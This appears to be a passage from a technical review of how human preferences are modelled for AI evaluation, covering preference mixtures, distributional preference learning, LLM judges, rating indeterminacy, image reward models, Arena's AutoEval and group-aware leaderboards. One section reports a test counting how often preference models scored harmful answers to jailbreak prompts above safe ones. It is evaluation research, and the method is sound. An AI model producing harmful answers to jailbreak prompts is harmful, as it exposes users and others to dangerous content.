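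### Hidden types

An evaluator who doesn't know the relevant groups can try to find them in the votes. A mixture model assumes that there are several types of people, and that each type t makes up a share wₜ of the population and has its own Bradley–Terry scores. The overall vote share of i against j is

P(i beats j) = Σₜ wₜ / (1 + e^(−(sᵢₜ − sⱼₜ)))

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a method with three steps:

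1. For each person, count how many more times each option won than lost.
2. Put people with similar counts in the same cluster.
3. Fit one set of Bradley–Terry scores to each cluster.

If everyone in the polarised population votes on all three pairs, half have counts of +2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C, and the other half have the reverse, so the two clusters are obvious. The counts are also less noisy than the full list of a person's votes, which makes clustering more accurate. Wu and colleagues show that the scores stay close to the truth even when a few people are in the wrong cluster.

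Such clusters take a lot of votes to find. Wu and colleagues prove that their method estimates almost everyone's preferences if the people of each type together supply about r × max(m, n) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where r is the number of types, m the number of options and n the number of people. If the types are equally common and there are more people than options, this is roughly r² comparisons per person, up to the same factors. Four types would therefore take about four times as many comparisons per person as two.

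The evaluator also has to decide how many types to look for. The mixed population contains six, but a program asked for two will still return two clusters, and they may look like real groups. A sensible check is to hold back some votes from each person and test whether the scores for that person's cluster predict those votes better than a single set of scores for everyone.

On a site where people write their own prompts, clusters could also consist of people who ask about different things. A programmer and a poet might judge the same answers identically, but their votes would favour different models.

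### Models of individual judges

The most detailed approach estimates a score θᵤᵢ for each person u and option i, so that

P(person u prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵤᵢ − θᵤⱼ)))

As *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) points out, without further assumptions one person's votes provide no information about anyone else, so the evaluator has to learn each person's scores separately. The usual solution is to assume that everybody judges by the same few features but gives them different weights:

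θᵤᵢ = wᵤ₁fᵢ₁ + wᵤ₂fᵢ₂ + … + wᵤᵣfᵢᵣ

Here fᵢ₁ might be how detailed option i is and wᵤ₁ how much person u likes detail. The program estimates both the features and the weights from the votes, so the features have no names. Streaming services use similar methods to recommend films.

*Preference Completion* (2015) calculates how many votes this takes. With n people, m options and r features, each person has to make at least about r(1 + m/n) comparisons, and that number multiplied by a squared logarithm is enough. For 1,000 people, 30 models and three features, the two figures are about 3 and 150 comparisons per person, ignoring constants that the formulas don't specify. Arena's early data had fewer than three votes per user, which is probably too few. Community Alignment is more promising, with a median of 67 choices per person.

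However, these calculations assume a fixed list of options that many people judge. That suits a comparison of 30 models, but a preference model has to score new answers, sometimes for people who have never voted. It therefore has to estimate the features from the text and the weights from any available information about the person.

Jury Learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a neural network to predict how each judge would rate the toxicity of an online comment, based on the text, the judge's identity and their demographic characteristics. The developer then chooses the composition of a jury, for example six women and six men, and the program draws many juries with that composition and reports their typical verdict. The developer therefore has to state whose views count instead of accepting whoever happened to label the data. The jurors' verdicts are still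 predictions, and if the training data contain few judges from a group, the predictions for that group may reflect a stereotype.

A weighted sum of features can't describe every taste. Someone may like answers of medium length and dislike very short or very long ones, but a single weight on length can only express "longer is better" or "shorter is better". *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) instead gives each person their own curve over the shared features. It sets each person's average score to zero, since comparisons can't show whether somebody likes all the options or none of them. The method covers individual rankings and the combined ranking of many users.

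An evaluator still needs repeated votes on the same pair to learn how strong a person's preferences are. Aiyer and Shao propose limiting this burden by picking the number of repetitions at random for each person and task, so most people answer only a few times and a few answer often. The average number of repetitions doesn't grow as the gap between models shrinks, although the maximum does. Their calculation covers only the ranking by average utility, not how many repetitions an accurate estimate for each person would take.

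### Distributional preference learning

Most existing collections of votes are anonymous and contain one vote per pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning for such data. Instead of one score, the preference model predicts a distribution of utilities for each output. One version predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ, with

P(a beats b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

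This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each output. The other version, called categorical, predicts the probability of each of ten utility levels between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that a voter prefers a to b is the probability that a's level is higher, plus half the probability that the levels are equal. Unlike a bell curve, the categorical version can describe an output that half of people love and half hate.

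We can learn about spread even from anonymous votes by looking at how an output does against opponents of different quality. Suppose Q and X both have an average utility of 1, but Q's standard deviation is 0.5 and X's is 2. Their opponents each have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Opponent | Vote share of Q | Vote share of X |
|---|---|---|
| Weak output, with an average of 0 | 92% | 69% |
| Strong output, with an average of 2 | 8% | 31% |

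Q almost always beats the weak output and loses to the strong one, while X's results against both are closer to even. A model can reproduce this pattern by giving X a larger spread than Q, but not by giving each output a single score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on simulated outputs numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an output's utility equalled its number for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it was equally likely to be twice the number or zero. Both versions of the method correctly predicted a wide spread of utilities for the outputs above 0.8.

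### Helpful and harmless answers

They then used HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, judges had chosen the more helpful and honest of two chatbot answers, and in the other half the less harmful one. If a developer mixes the two halves, the instruction each judge followed becomes hidden context.

In the original data, most prompts in the helpfulness half were ordinary requests, while most in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A preference model could therefore infer from the prompt which standard the judges had been told to apply. To remove this clue, Siththaranjan and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 judge a random half of the comparisons again by the opposite standard. The new labels were noisy, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the original judges only 63% of the time when it used the same standard as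 they had. The experiment shows whether the method can detect a conflict that the researchers deliberately hid, but not how much hidden context the original data contained.

To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole data set, they used

r² = variance of the average utilities / (variance of the average utilities + average variance within outputs)

An r² of 1 means that the text of an answer fully determines its utility, and lower values mean that something else matters.

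| Training data | r², average and spread | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the mixed data, as it should be. But the two versions gave very different results for the same data. For helpfulness alone, the share of variance attributed to hidden context was 11% in one version and 37% in the other. One likely reason is that the researchers trained the categorical version with a small reward for spreading its probabilities, which kept training stable. r² is therefore useful mainly for comparing data sets with the same version of the method, and an r² of 0.53 doesn't mean that hidden context causes 47% of the variation in people's judgements.

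The second test used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 pairs of answers to such prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer, and counted how often each preference model scored the harmful answer higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with people about which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

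| Preference model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, ranked by average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
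| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement on jailbreaks came from ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their distribution, which is close to the worst judgement they might receive. When the researchers ranked answers by average utility instead, both versions did slightly worse than the model with one score. Harmful answers to jailbreak prompts tend to have a wide spread because they rate well by one standard and terribly by the other. Suppose such an answer has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a refusal has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The harmful answer has the higher average, but its 1st percentile is 1 − 2.33 × 1.5 = −2.5, compared with −1.4 for the refusal.

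With only 187 pairs, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about five or six points. The fall from 25.1% to 13.4% is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the fall to 20.3% could be. The test measured only which answer the preference models favoured. The researchers didn't train chatbots with these models, so it is unknown how many jailbreaks would have succeeded.

As Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, it is simpler for a developer who knows which instruction each judge followed to train one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then decide how to combine them. The model trained only on harmlessness favoured the harmful answer in 3.7% of pairs. Distributional preference learning is for cases where nobody recorded the instruction, or where judges interpreted the same instruction differently.

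### How to read the predicted spread

The predicted spread may reflect disagreement between people or momentary inconsistency, since hidden context includes both. More votes wouldn't shrink it to zero, because it isn't sampling uncertainty. As with any split in anonymous votes, the evaluator would have to ask some of the same people again to distinguish disagreement from inconsistency. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the outputs with the largest spread before releasing a system.

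The spread has no natural unit, because multiplying every average and every standard deviation by ten leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The estimates can show that one output has a wider spread than another, but not that people gain or lose a great deal from it.

The method also treats the utilities of two outputs as independent. Its formula has no covariance term, although people who like one detailed answer probably like other detailed answers too. In the polarised and mixed populations, every vote share is 50%. Equal averages fit these votes perfectly whatever the standard deviations, so the predicted spread would depend on the starting values and other details of training. On real data, differences in quality between outputs provide some information, but the estimates still rely on an assumption that pairwise votes can't fully test.

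Ranking outputs by their worst likely judgement can also withhold information from the people who need it. In the Pell Grant example, most students lose 1 unit from reading about the grant, so the 1st percentile would be −1 for mentioning it and 0 for leaving it out, even if the method estimated the utilities perfectly. This ranking would therefore favour leaving it out, just as the majority vote did. To tell a harmful answer from one that is vital to a minority, a developer has to find out who disagrees and why, which is much easier if the data include who cast each vote and what instructions they followed.

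## Automatic judges that predict human preferences

A new model starts with no votes, and collecting enough to rank it can take days. Comparing a long list of models directly takes even more votes. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, compared every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, which took 173,250 comparisons. They used a language model as the judge instead of people, then repeated the comparisons with four other language models as judges.

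### Preference models and LLM judges

To build a preference model, developers usually start with a model that already processes text or images and add a small network that turns its output into one score. They then train the preference model on past votes until the winner of each comparison tends to score higher than the loser. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a predicted vote share.

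An LLM judge needs no training on votes. The evaluator gives an ordinary language model the prompt, both answers and some instructions, and asks which answer is better. This is easy to set up, but LLM judges can favour long answers or whichever answer comes first.

Evaluators usually check an automatic judge by comparing its ranking of models with a human ranking. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, wanted an automatic benchmark to correlate with human preferences and to separate models with high confidence.

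Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the first of these with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. To save money, many benchmarks compare every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, anchor-based rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with the judge's ranking from all the comparisons, so they agreed on about 95% of pairs. Their average tau with Arena's human ranking was 0.48, or agreement on 74% of pairs. Some of that gap may come from the prompts, which were limited to difficult tasks and creative writing, while Arena's visitors ask a wider range of questions.

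The choice of anchor also mattered. When the anchor was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, tau with the human ranking fell to 0.32. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons gave no information about how the others ranked. *Decentralized Arena* (2026), in which many language models judge one another, reports a correlation with human judgements of up to 97% across 66 models. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a list with larger gaps between models is easier to put in order.

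### Scoring a predicted split

A judge can rank models well without accurately predicting how evenly people split on a pair of answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. A judge that always picks A matches the majority but only 60% of individuals, which is the most any fixed answer can match. Evaluators who test judges against individual votes should therefore not expect 100% accuracy. If they test against the majority preference instead, a judge that gives A a nearly 100% chance of being preferred scores the same as one that gives it 60%.

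To tell these judges apart, the evaluator has to score the predicted probability. One common score is log loss, which is also the usual training loss for soft labels. If q is the actual vote share and p the predicted one, two others are

KL divergence = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

squared error = (p − q)²

Lower is better for all three.

| Predicted share for A, when the actual share is 60% | Expected log loss | KL divergence | Squared error |
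|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 1.23 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The 95% prediction is right about the winner but has a worse log loss than a prediction of 50%. Even predicting the correct probability gives a log loss of 0.67, because nobody can know how the next voter will choose. KL divergence is the log loss minus this unavoidable part.

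Log loss works with one vote per pair, as long as there are many pairs. The other two scores compare the prediction with a vote share, so they need several votes per pair, as soft labels do.

An evaluator can also check calibration with one vote per pair, by collecting all the pairs for which the judge gave one answer about a 60% chance and counting how often that answer won. But a calibrated judge's predictions can still be uninformative about individual pairs. Suppose people prefer the first answer by 90 to 10 on half the pairs and prefer the second by 70 to 30 on the other half. A judge that always gives the first answer a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated, with a log loss of 0.67. A judge that predicts the correct split on each pair has a log loss of 0.47.

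### Rating indeterminacy

These scores depend on the assumption that votes record what people think. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that votes may not do this when people must give a single answer. They study tasks in which a person may find more than one rating reasonable, which they later called rating indeterminacy.

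Suppose 40 out of 100 people think only "toxic" fits a comment, 30 think only "not toxic" fits, and 30 would accept either. If the last 30 choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one, "not toxic" wins by 60 to 40. Suppose an LLM judge is run 100 times and its judgements of which labels fit split in the same proportions, but it picks "toxic" when both fit. It then answers "toxic" 70 times. The judge seems to disagree with people, although they differ only in which label they pick when both fit.

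Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each person for a response set, meaning every rating they find reasonable. In the example, 70% of people and of the judge's runs would include "toxic", and 60% of each would include "not toxic". They prove that these figures can't be recovered from forced choices unless there is an option for each possible set, such as "either". In their simulations, adding that option made one rating per item as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

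They then compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The human data contained only forced choices, so they had to assume how many people who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted that label. The table shows how often the selected judge would make the same decision as people, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of people would accept the label.

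| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Best of the five judges | Judge selected by agreement with the majority | Judge selected by squared error on response sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 84% | 55% | 79% |
| 40% | 100% | 42% | 96% |

Guerdan and colleagues conclude that the usual method can select a judge that performs 34% worse than the best one (55% rather than 84% in the fourth row). But in the first three rows, the usual method selected the best judge and the response-set method selected a much worse one. These results are good evidence that the choice of method can change which judge looks best, but not that the usual method normally fails. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine language models, and reports losses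 of up to 31%.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

Before an LLM judge produces a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and evaluators normally keep only the most likely. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) instead averages all the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 1, and gives another a 100% chance of a 3. The first answer scores higher if we use the most likely rating (4 against 3), but lower if we use the average (2.65 against 3).

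The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With the average, judges also did better in 30 of 40 cases when they gave the rating straight away instead of reasoning in writing first. This may be because written reasoning commits the judge to one verdict, so the probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty.

These results show that the probabilities contain useful information, but the results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether people split 60–40 on a pair when the judge gives A a 60% chance. The judge's uncertainty may concern something else, such as whether a calculation in the answer is correct. Asking the same judge many times doesn't solve this. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that LLM judges are inconsistent with themselves, but the variation in one judge's verdicts needn't match the disagreement in a population.

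Testing directly whether LLM judges are too certain therefore requires many people to judge each pair. Jiang and colleagues' data, with 25 human judges for each of 500 pairs, would suit this test. The vote share on any one pair is only a rough estimate, but 500 pairs would be enough to detect a general tendency towards overconfidence.

If a judge is overconfident, an evaluator can move its predictions toward 50% by dividing their log-odds by a constant. Dividing by 2 turns an 80% prediction into 67%. This can correct the overconfidence on average, but every 80% prediction becomes 67%, whether it concerns a mistake that everyone would notice or a matter of taste.

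### Image preference models

Image researchers have trained preference models on large collections of human choices. An early example is PickScore, which Yuval Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic, their 2023 dataset of about 584,000 user comparisons of generated images. The Multi-dimensional Preference Score, which Sixian Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores several qualities of an image separately. These scores don't show how many people care most about each quality. Two people may agree that one picture is more beautiful and the other matches the prompt better, yet choose differently because they care about different qualities.

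*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger data set, HPDv3, with 1.17 million comparisons of 1.08 million images, including real photographs. Most of the images came from generators, and some of the choices came from users of the image service Midjourney. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair that Ma and colleagues sent out for annotation. To qualify, these annotators had to match professional artists' judgements on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

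Most earlier preference models give each image one score. HPSv3 instead predicts a bell curve of scores with average μ and spread σ, like one version of distributional preference learning. The predicted chance that one image beats another is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over both curves. If the averages differ by 2 and there is no spread, the image with the higher average has an 88% chance of winning. If both images have a σ of 2, its chance falls to about 73%. Training raises the predicted probability of the image that people chose, so a large σ limits the penalty when a prediction is wrong.

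The table shows how often four preference models picked the image that people had preferred, on test data from four collections.

| Preference model | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| Human Preference Score v2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| Multi-dimensional Preference Score | 67.5% | 63.1% | 83.5% | 64.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

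HPSv3's lead is largest on HPDv3, its own dataset. Training data probably explain most of that lead, because the same design trained only on Pick-a-Pic scored 64.9% on HPDv3. Predicting a spread of scores instead of a single score raised accuracy only slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3 and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic.

Ma and colleagues describe σ as a way to handle uncertainty or errors in people's choices. σ is unlikely to measure how much people disagree, because the researchers kept an annotated pair for training only if its confidence score was at least 0.95. An 8-to-1 split had a confidence of 0.98 and would have qualified. A 60–40 split would normally have fallen below the threshold, so HPSv3's training data included few such pairs from these annotators. For the pairs they kept, training used only the winner and not the vote shares.

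HPSv3 also learned from other collections, including 350,000 comparisons from Pick-a-Pic and 150,000 choices by Midjourney users. These contain more disagreement, but σ could just as well reflect careless choices or unfamiliar kinds of image. To find out, someone would have to compare the predicted probabilities with the vote shares on pairs that the confidence filter removed.

HPSv3 is more convincing for ranking image generators than for predicting individual choices. Its ranking of 11 generators had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking. A preference model that is wrong on nearly a quarter of individual pairs can still rank generators well, because many of its errors cancel out over thousands of images.

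### Combining scarce human votes with automatic ones

An evaluator can use a small number of human votes to correct an estimate based on many automatic ones. Suppose an LLM judge prefers model A on 70% of 10,000 prompts. The evaluator also has human votes on 500 of those prompts, where the judge prefers A on 68% and people prefer it on 60%. The judge overrates A by 8 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 prompts is 62%. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, makes this kind of correction and calculates the remaining uncertainty.

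This requires human votes on the model being tested. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, rank a model that has none. Their method, ANCHOR, assumes that people's votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that each LLM judge m follows

ln(odds of i over j) = cₘ × (sᵢ − sⱼ) + bias

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the human scores, and cₘ measures how strongly the judge responds to the difference between them. If cₘ is 2, the judge turns a 60–40 human split into about 69–31. The bias depends on features of the answers, such as their length.

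ANCHOR estimates the old models' scores from human votes, then estimates each judge's sensitivity and bias from its verdicts on those models. Suppose a new model wins 70% of a judge's comparisons with an old one, which is a log-odds of 0.85. If the judge's bias towards the new model's longer answers accounts for 0.30 of that, and its sensitivity is 1.5, the human score difference is (0.85 − 0.30) / 1.5 = 0.37. This difference predicts that people would prefer the new model 59% of the time.

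Zhou and colleagues tested this on 20 Arena models, using 23,284 comparisons by humans and about 188,000 by LLM judges. They treated each model in turn as new and hid its human votes. The estimated rank was off by 0.55 places on average, compared with 0.85 for the next best method. The estimated score was typically off by about 32 points on Arena's scale.

The intervals were less reliable, containing the human score for only 14 of the 20 models when they should have contained it for about 19. That comparison is slightly unfair because the human scores were also estimates, and the intervals didn't allow for their error. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat these intervals as real 95% intervals.

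A small sample of human votes limits the precision of the estimated score, however many automatic votes the evaluator collects. If all the human scores were twice as far apart and every judge were half as sensitive, the judges' verdicts would look exactly the same, and only human votes can distinguish the two cases. An exception is the gap between two equally good models, which is zero on any scale.

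ANCHOR estimates one human score per model. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, instead try to estimate the distribution of human ratings for each model, or pair of models, on each prompt. They describe a rater k's view of model i on prompt j by

Ψᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ θᵢᵣ αⱼᵣ γₖᵣ

where θᵢᵣ is how good the model is at skill r, αⱼᵣ is how much the prompt needs that skill, and γₖᵣ is how much the rater values it. A further set of thresholds turns the result into probabilities for each rating, or for a win, a tie and a loss.

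The method uses automatic ratings to estimate each model's skills and the skills each prompt requires, then holds these estimates fixed. It uses the human votes only to estimate how much people value each skill and where the thresholds lie. With five skills and three possible verdicts, it has to estimate only seven numbers from the votes, so a small sample can be enough. Maia Polo and colleagues report that with 10% of the human labels, the method recovered the rankings of models within categories of prompts.

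However, the formula treats all people as a single rater, so it can't separate lasting differences between people from momentary inconsistency. Its confidence intervals also treat the quantities learned from automatic ratings as exact, which is reasonable only if those ratings are very numerous.

### Arena's AutoEval

Arena began publishing automatic scores on July 30, 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). The system, called AutoEval, gives a new model a provisional score until enough people have voted. Arena's *autoeval scores* describes four steps:

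1. Take real prompts and answers from recent votes.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Score both answers with a preference model, and turn the difference into a "soft vote", such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other.
4. Combine these soft votes with the human votes on other models to calculate an Arena score.

The preference model was trained on millions of Arena votes. The company says the model predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges and can rank a new model in under an hour.

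To test AutoEval, Arena trained a preference model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The correlation between the automatic and human rankings was above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their human scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. Near the top of the leaderboard, though, a 15-point gap can cover about five places.

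Testing on later models is a good design because the preference model couldn't have learned from votes on them. But all these figures come from Arena itself, and the test covers only a few months. Arena acknowledges that users' expectations change and that differences between models become subtler, so it has to keep training the preference model on recent votes.

Arena recognises that "different users value different qualities", but the preference model gives each answer one score, so it predicts the same split whoever is voting. Arena called AutoEval's ratings "calibrated" in its announcement, but reported only correlations and accuracy there. It didn't show how often answers with a predicted 60% chance of winning actually win.

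## Leaderboards that keep disagreement visible

Suppose a company wants to replace its chatbot and has asked users to compare the current one with two candidates, X and Y. The company receives 80% of its prompts in English and 20% in Polish.

| Candidate | Vote share on English prompts | Vote share on Polish prompts | Overall vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 35% | 63% |
| Y | 58% | 55% | 57% |

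A single ranking puts X first, although most people who write in Polish prefer the current chatbot to X. If the company can run only one model, X gives the highest overall vote share, while Y avoids leaving either group worse off. If it can run both, using X for English and Y for Polish raises the overall share to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 55% = 67%.

The best way to report votes therefore depends on the decision that readers have to make.

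| What the leaderboard reports | Decision it serves | Votes needed | Privacy cost | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, with vote shares and spread | Choosing one default for everyone | Fewest | None, unless it shows groups | Easy to read |
| A ranking per group | Choosing a model for a known group | Thousands per group | Each voter's group | Many lists to compare |
| A ranking per prompt | Choosing a model for a task | Over a million to train a predictor | The user's own prompts | A prediction that is hard to check |
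| The score in the worst-served group | Avoiding a bad result for any group | Enough in the smallest group | Each voter's group | One number, but it depends on the grouping |
| A jury's combined score | Balancing people's interests explicitly | Many judgements per juror | A profile of each juror | One number, but it depends on a formula |
| One ranking built to represent factions | Drawing up a shortlist | Up to dozens of comparisons per person | A link between each person's votes | Looks ordinary, but a higher place no longer means more popular |

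### Adding detail to one ranking

A ranking is easier to interpret if its scores are vote shares. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* scores each model by the number of points it is expected to earn from one comparison with each of the 27 other models, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. A score of 18 therefore means the model is expected to earn two-thirds of the 27 available points.

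If a leaderboard printed each model's lowest and highest share of the votes in any group beside its overall score, readers could distinguish a model that wins half the votes in every group from one that wins 80% in half of the groups and 20% in the others. HUMAINE provides more detail by reporting results by age, ethnicity and politics. If the evaluator knows nothing about the voters, the leaderboard can at least show ties and "both are bad" votes separately.

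### A ranking per group

Arena's public data include the language of each prompt, so an evaluator can rank models separately for each language without asking voters about themselves. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues used 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026). They fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes and 388 more to votes grouped by language, language family, task or combinations of these, then looked for a few rankings that together predict most votes.

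A vote counts as covered if a ranking gave the actual winner a high enough probability, such as 65%. At one threshold, five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%.

Much of this improvement could come from the measure itself, which counts a vote as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it. Suppose every voter tosses a coin to choose between two models. The overall ranking gives each model a 50% chance and covers no votes. Two opposite rankings, each giving a different model a 70% chance, would cover every vote, although neither predicts votes better than chance. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that voters fall into five groups with different tastes.

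Moondra and colleagues also measured coverage on the votes they had used to fit the rankings, and some groups had as few as 50 votes. In votes on creative writing in Italian, for example, people preferred a Llama model to a GPT model, and OpenAI's o3 to a Nova model. No vote compared either of the first two models with either of the others, but the program still ranked all four. Grouping votes by language produced larger gaps between models than grouping them at random, which is some evidence of real differences between languages. However, the data don't identify voters, so they can't show whether people who write in different languages have different tastes or whether some models are worse at some languages.

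Small groups can look far more unusual than they are. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compares models on marketing ideas, the models' scores spanned about 0.47 among 6,860 male respondents and 0.49 among 3,871 female respondents. They spanned 1.7 among 128 non-binary respondents, which the paper attributes to sampling noise. A hierarchical model would pull such extreme scores towards the overall scores.

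According to *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts are requests for help with SQL, a database query language, so a stable SQL ranking would require 500,000 to 830,000 votes across the site.

Grouping people by age, ethnicity or politics also requires personal information, and narrow combinations of these traits can identify individuals. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) avoids this by forming 24 groups from how a question is phrased, including its language and whether the wording suggests knowledge of the subject. This tests whether a system works for people who phrase a question differently, but not whether different kinds of people want different answers.

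Readers can also combine several results themselves. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) recommend in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that benchmarks with several measures report all of them. They would put a model at the top unless another model does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. If each group's vote share is a measure, X and Y both stay at the top, because each does better in one language. With many groups, this rule may remove few models from the top, so readers still need a way to choose among those that remain.

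*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents an interface in which readers select kinds of prompts, give each a weight and see how Arena's ranking changes. This suits a buyer who knows what their staff will ask. A qualitative study suggests the interface makes evaluation more transparent, but doesn't establish that people choose better models with it.

### A ranking per prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard trains a language model to predict every model's Bradley–Terry score on a given prompt, which avoids collecting thousands of votes for every kind of prompt. Its only input is the prompt, whereas an ordinary preference model also needs the answers. Frick and colleagues trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes on 130 models. On 41,507 votes not used in training, it predicted people's choices better than the overall leaderboard did. The improvement was several times as large as the overall leaderboard's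 improvement over treating every outcome as equally likely.

The predictions can differ greatly between tasks. The predictor rated o1-mini much higher than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, for arithmetic but much lower for writing a suspenseful horror story.

A company can combine the predictions for its own past prompts into one ranking. In tests on Chinese and mathematical prompts, rankings made from predictions for 100 to 250 prompts came close to the ranking from actual votes. The company doesn't need any votes of its own, but it has to give its prompts to whoever runs the predictor.

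One version also uses the "both are bad" votes. It adds an imaginary bad model with a strength of 1, so the predicted chance that a voter rejects both answers is

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + γᵢ + γⱼ)

Voters would reject both models 20% of the time if each had a strength of 2, and 50% of the time if each had a strength of 0.5. Unlike ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, these strengths also measure how good the answers are in absolute terms.

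In January 2025, Frick and colleagues tested a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. It chose among 34 models and ranked first on Arena with 1,389 points, 25 more than the best single model, which corresponds to about 54% of the vote. In each system's weakest category of prompts, the router led by 51 points, or about 57% of the vote.

The test used real votes cast after training, so it is good evidence that the predictions were useful on Arena. A company's own users may judge answers differently. The predictor also gives the same ranking to everyone who enters the same prompt, so it can predict how people will split but not which answer a particular person wants.

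### The worst-served group

A model's worst-group score is the lowest vote share it receives in any group. In the example at the start, X scores 35% and Y scores 55%. This figure is useful for a public service that must offer everyone the same system.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a random choice between models. Suppose English speakers prefer one model to another by 70 to 30, and Polish speakers have the opposite preference. Either model alone gets only 30% of the vote against the other in one of the groups. Now suppose the company tosses a coin to choose the model for each request, and each group compares the result with the model it prefers. Half the time the coin picks that same model, which counts as a tie, so the company's share in either group is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40%.

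Khalaf and colleagues look for the lottery over models that gets the highest vote share against its strongest rival in the group where it does worst. They divided Arena's votes into four groups by prompt language. An ordinary maximal lottery, which pools the votes, put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their lottery spread the probability across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

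On votes held back for testing, these lotteries raised the lowest group's share and modestly reduced the shares of the groups that had done best. The same happened when Khalaf and colleagues divided HUMAINE's votes by ethnic group. They also proved that adding copies of a model doesn't change the other models' chances if the copies are no better than the original, so companies gain nothing by entering many weak versions.

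On the five pairs of models that divided Arena's language groups most, two randomly chosen groups favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time. These figures don't describe typical pairs. If the company knows each user's group, giving each group its favourite model is better than choosing between the two models at random.

A worst-group score makes noise look like unfairness, because the group reported tends to be one whose sampled votes happened to go against the model. Suppose a model's true share of the vote is 50% in each of 20 groups. With 100 sampled votes per group, its lowest observed share would average about 41%. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using half of the votes to find the worst-served group and the other half to measure that group's score.

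### A benchmark with a jury

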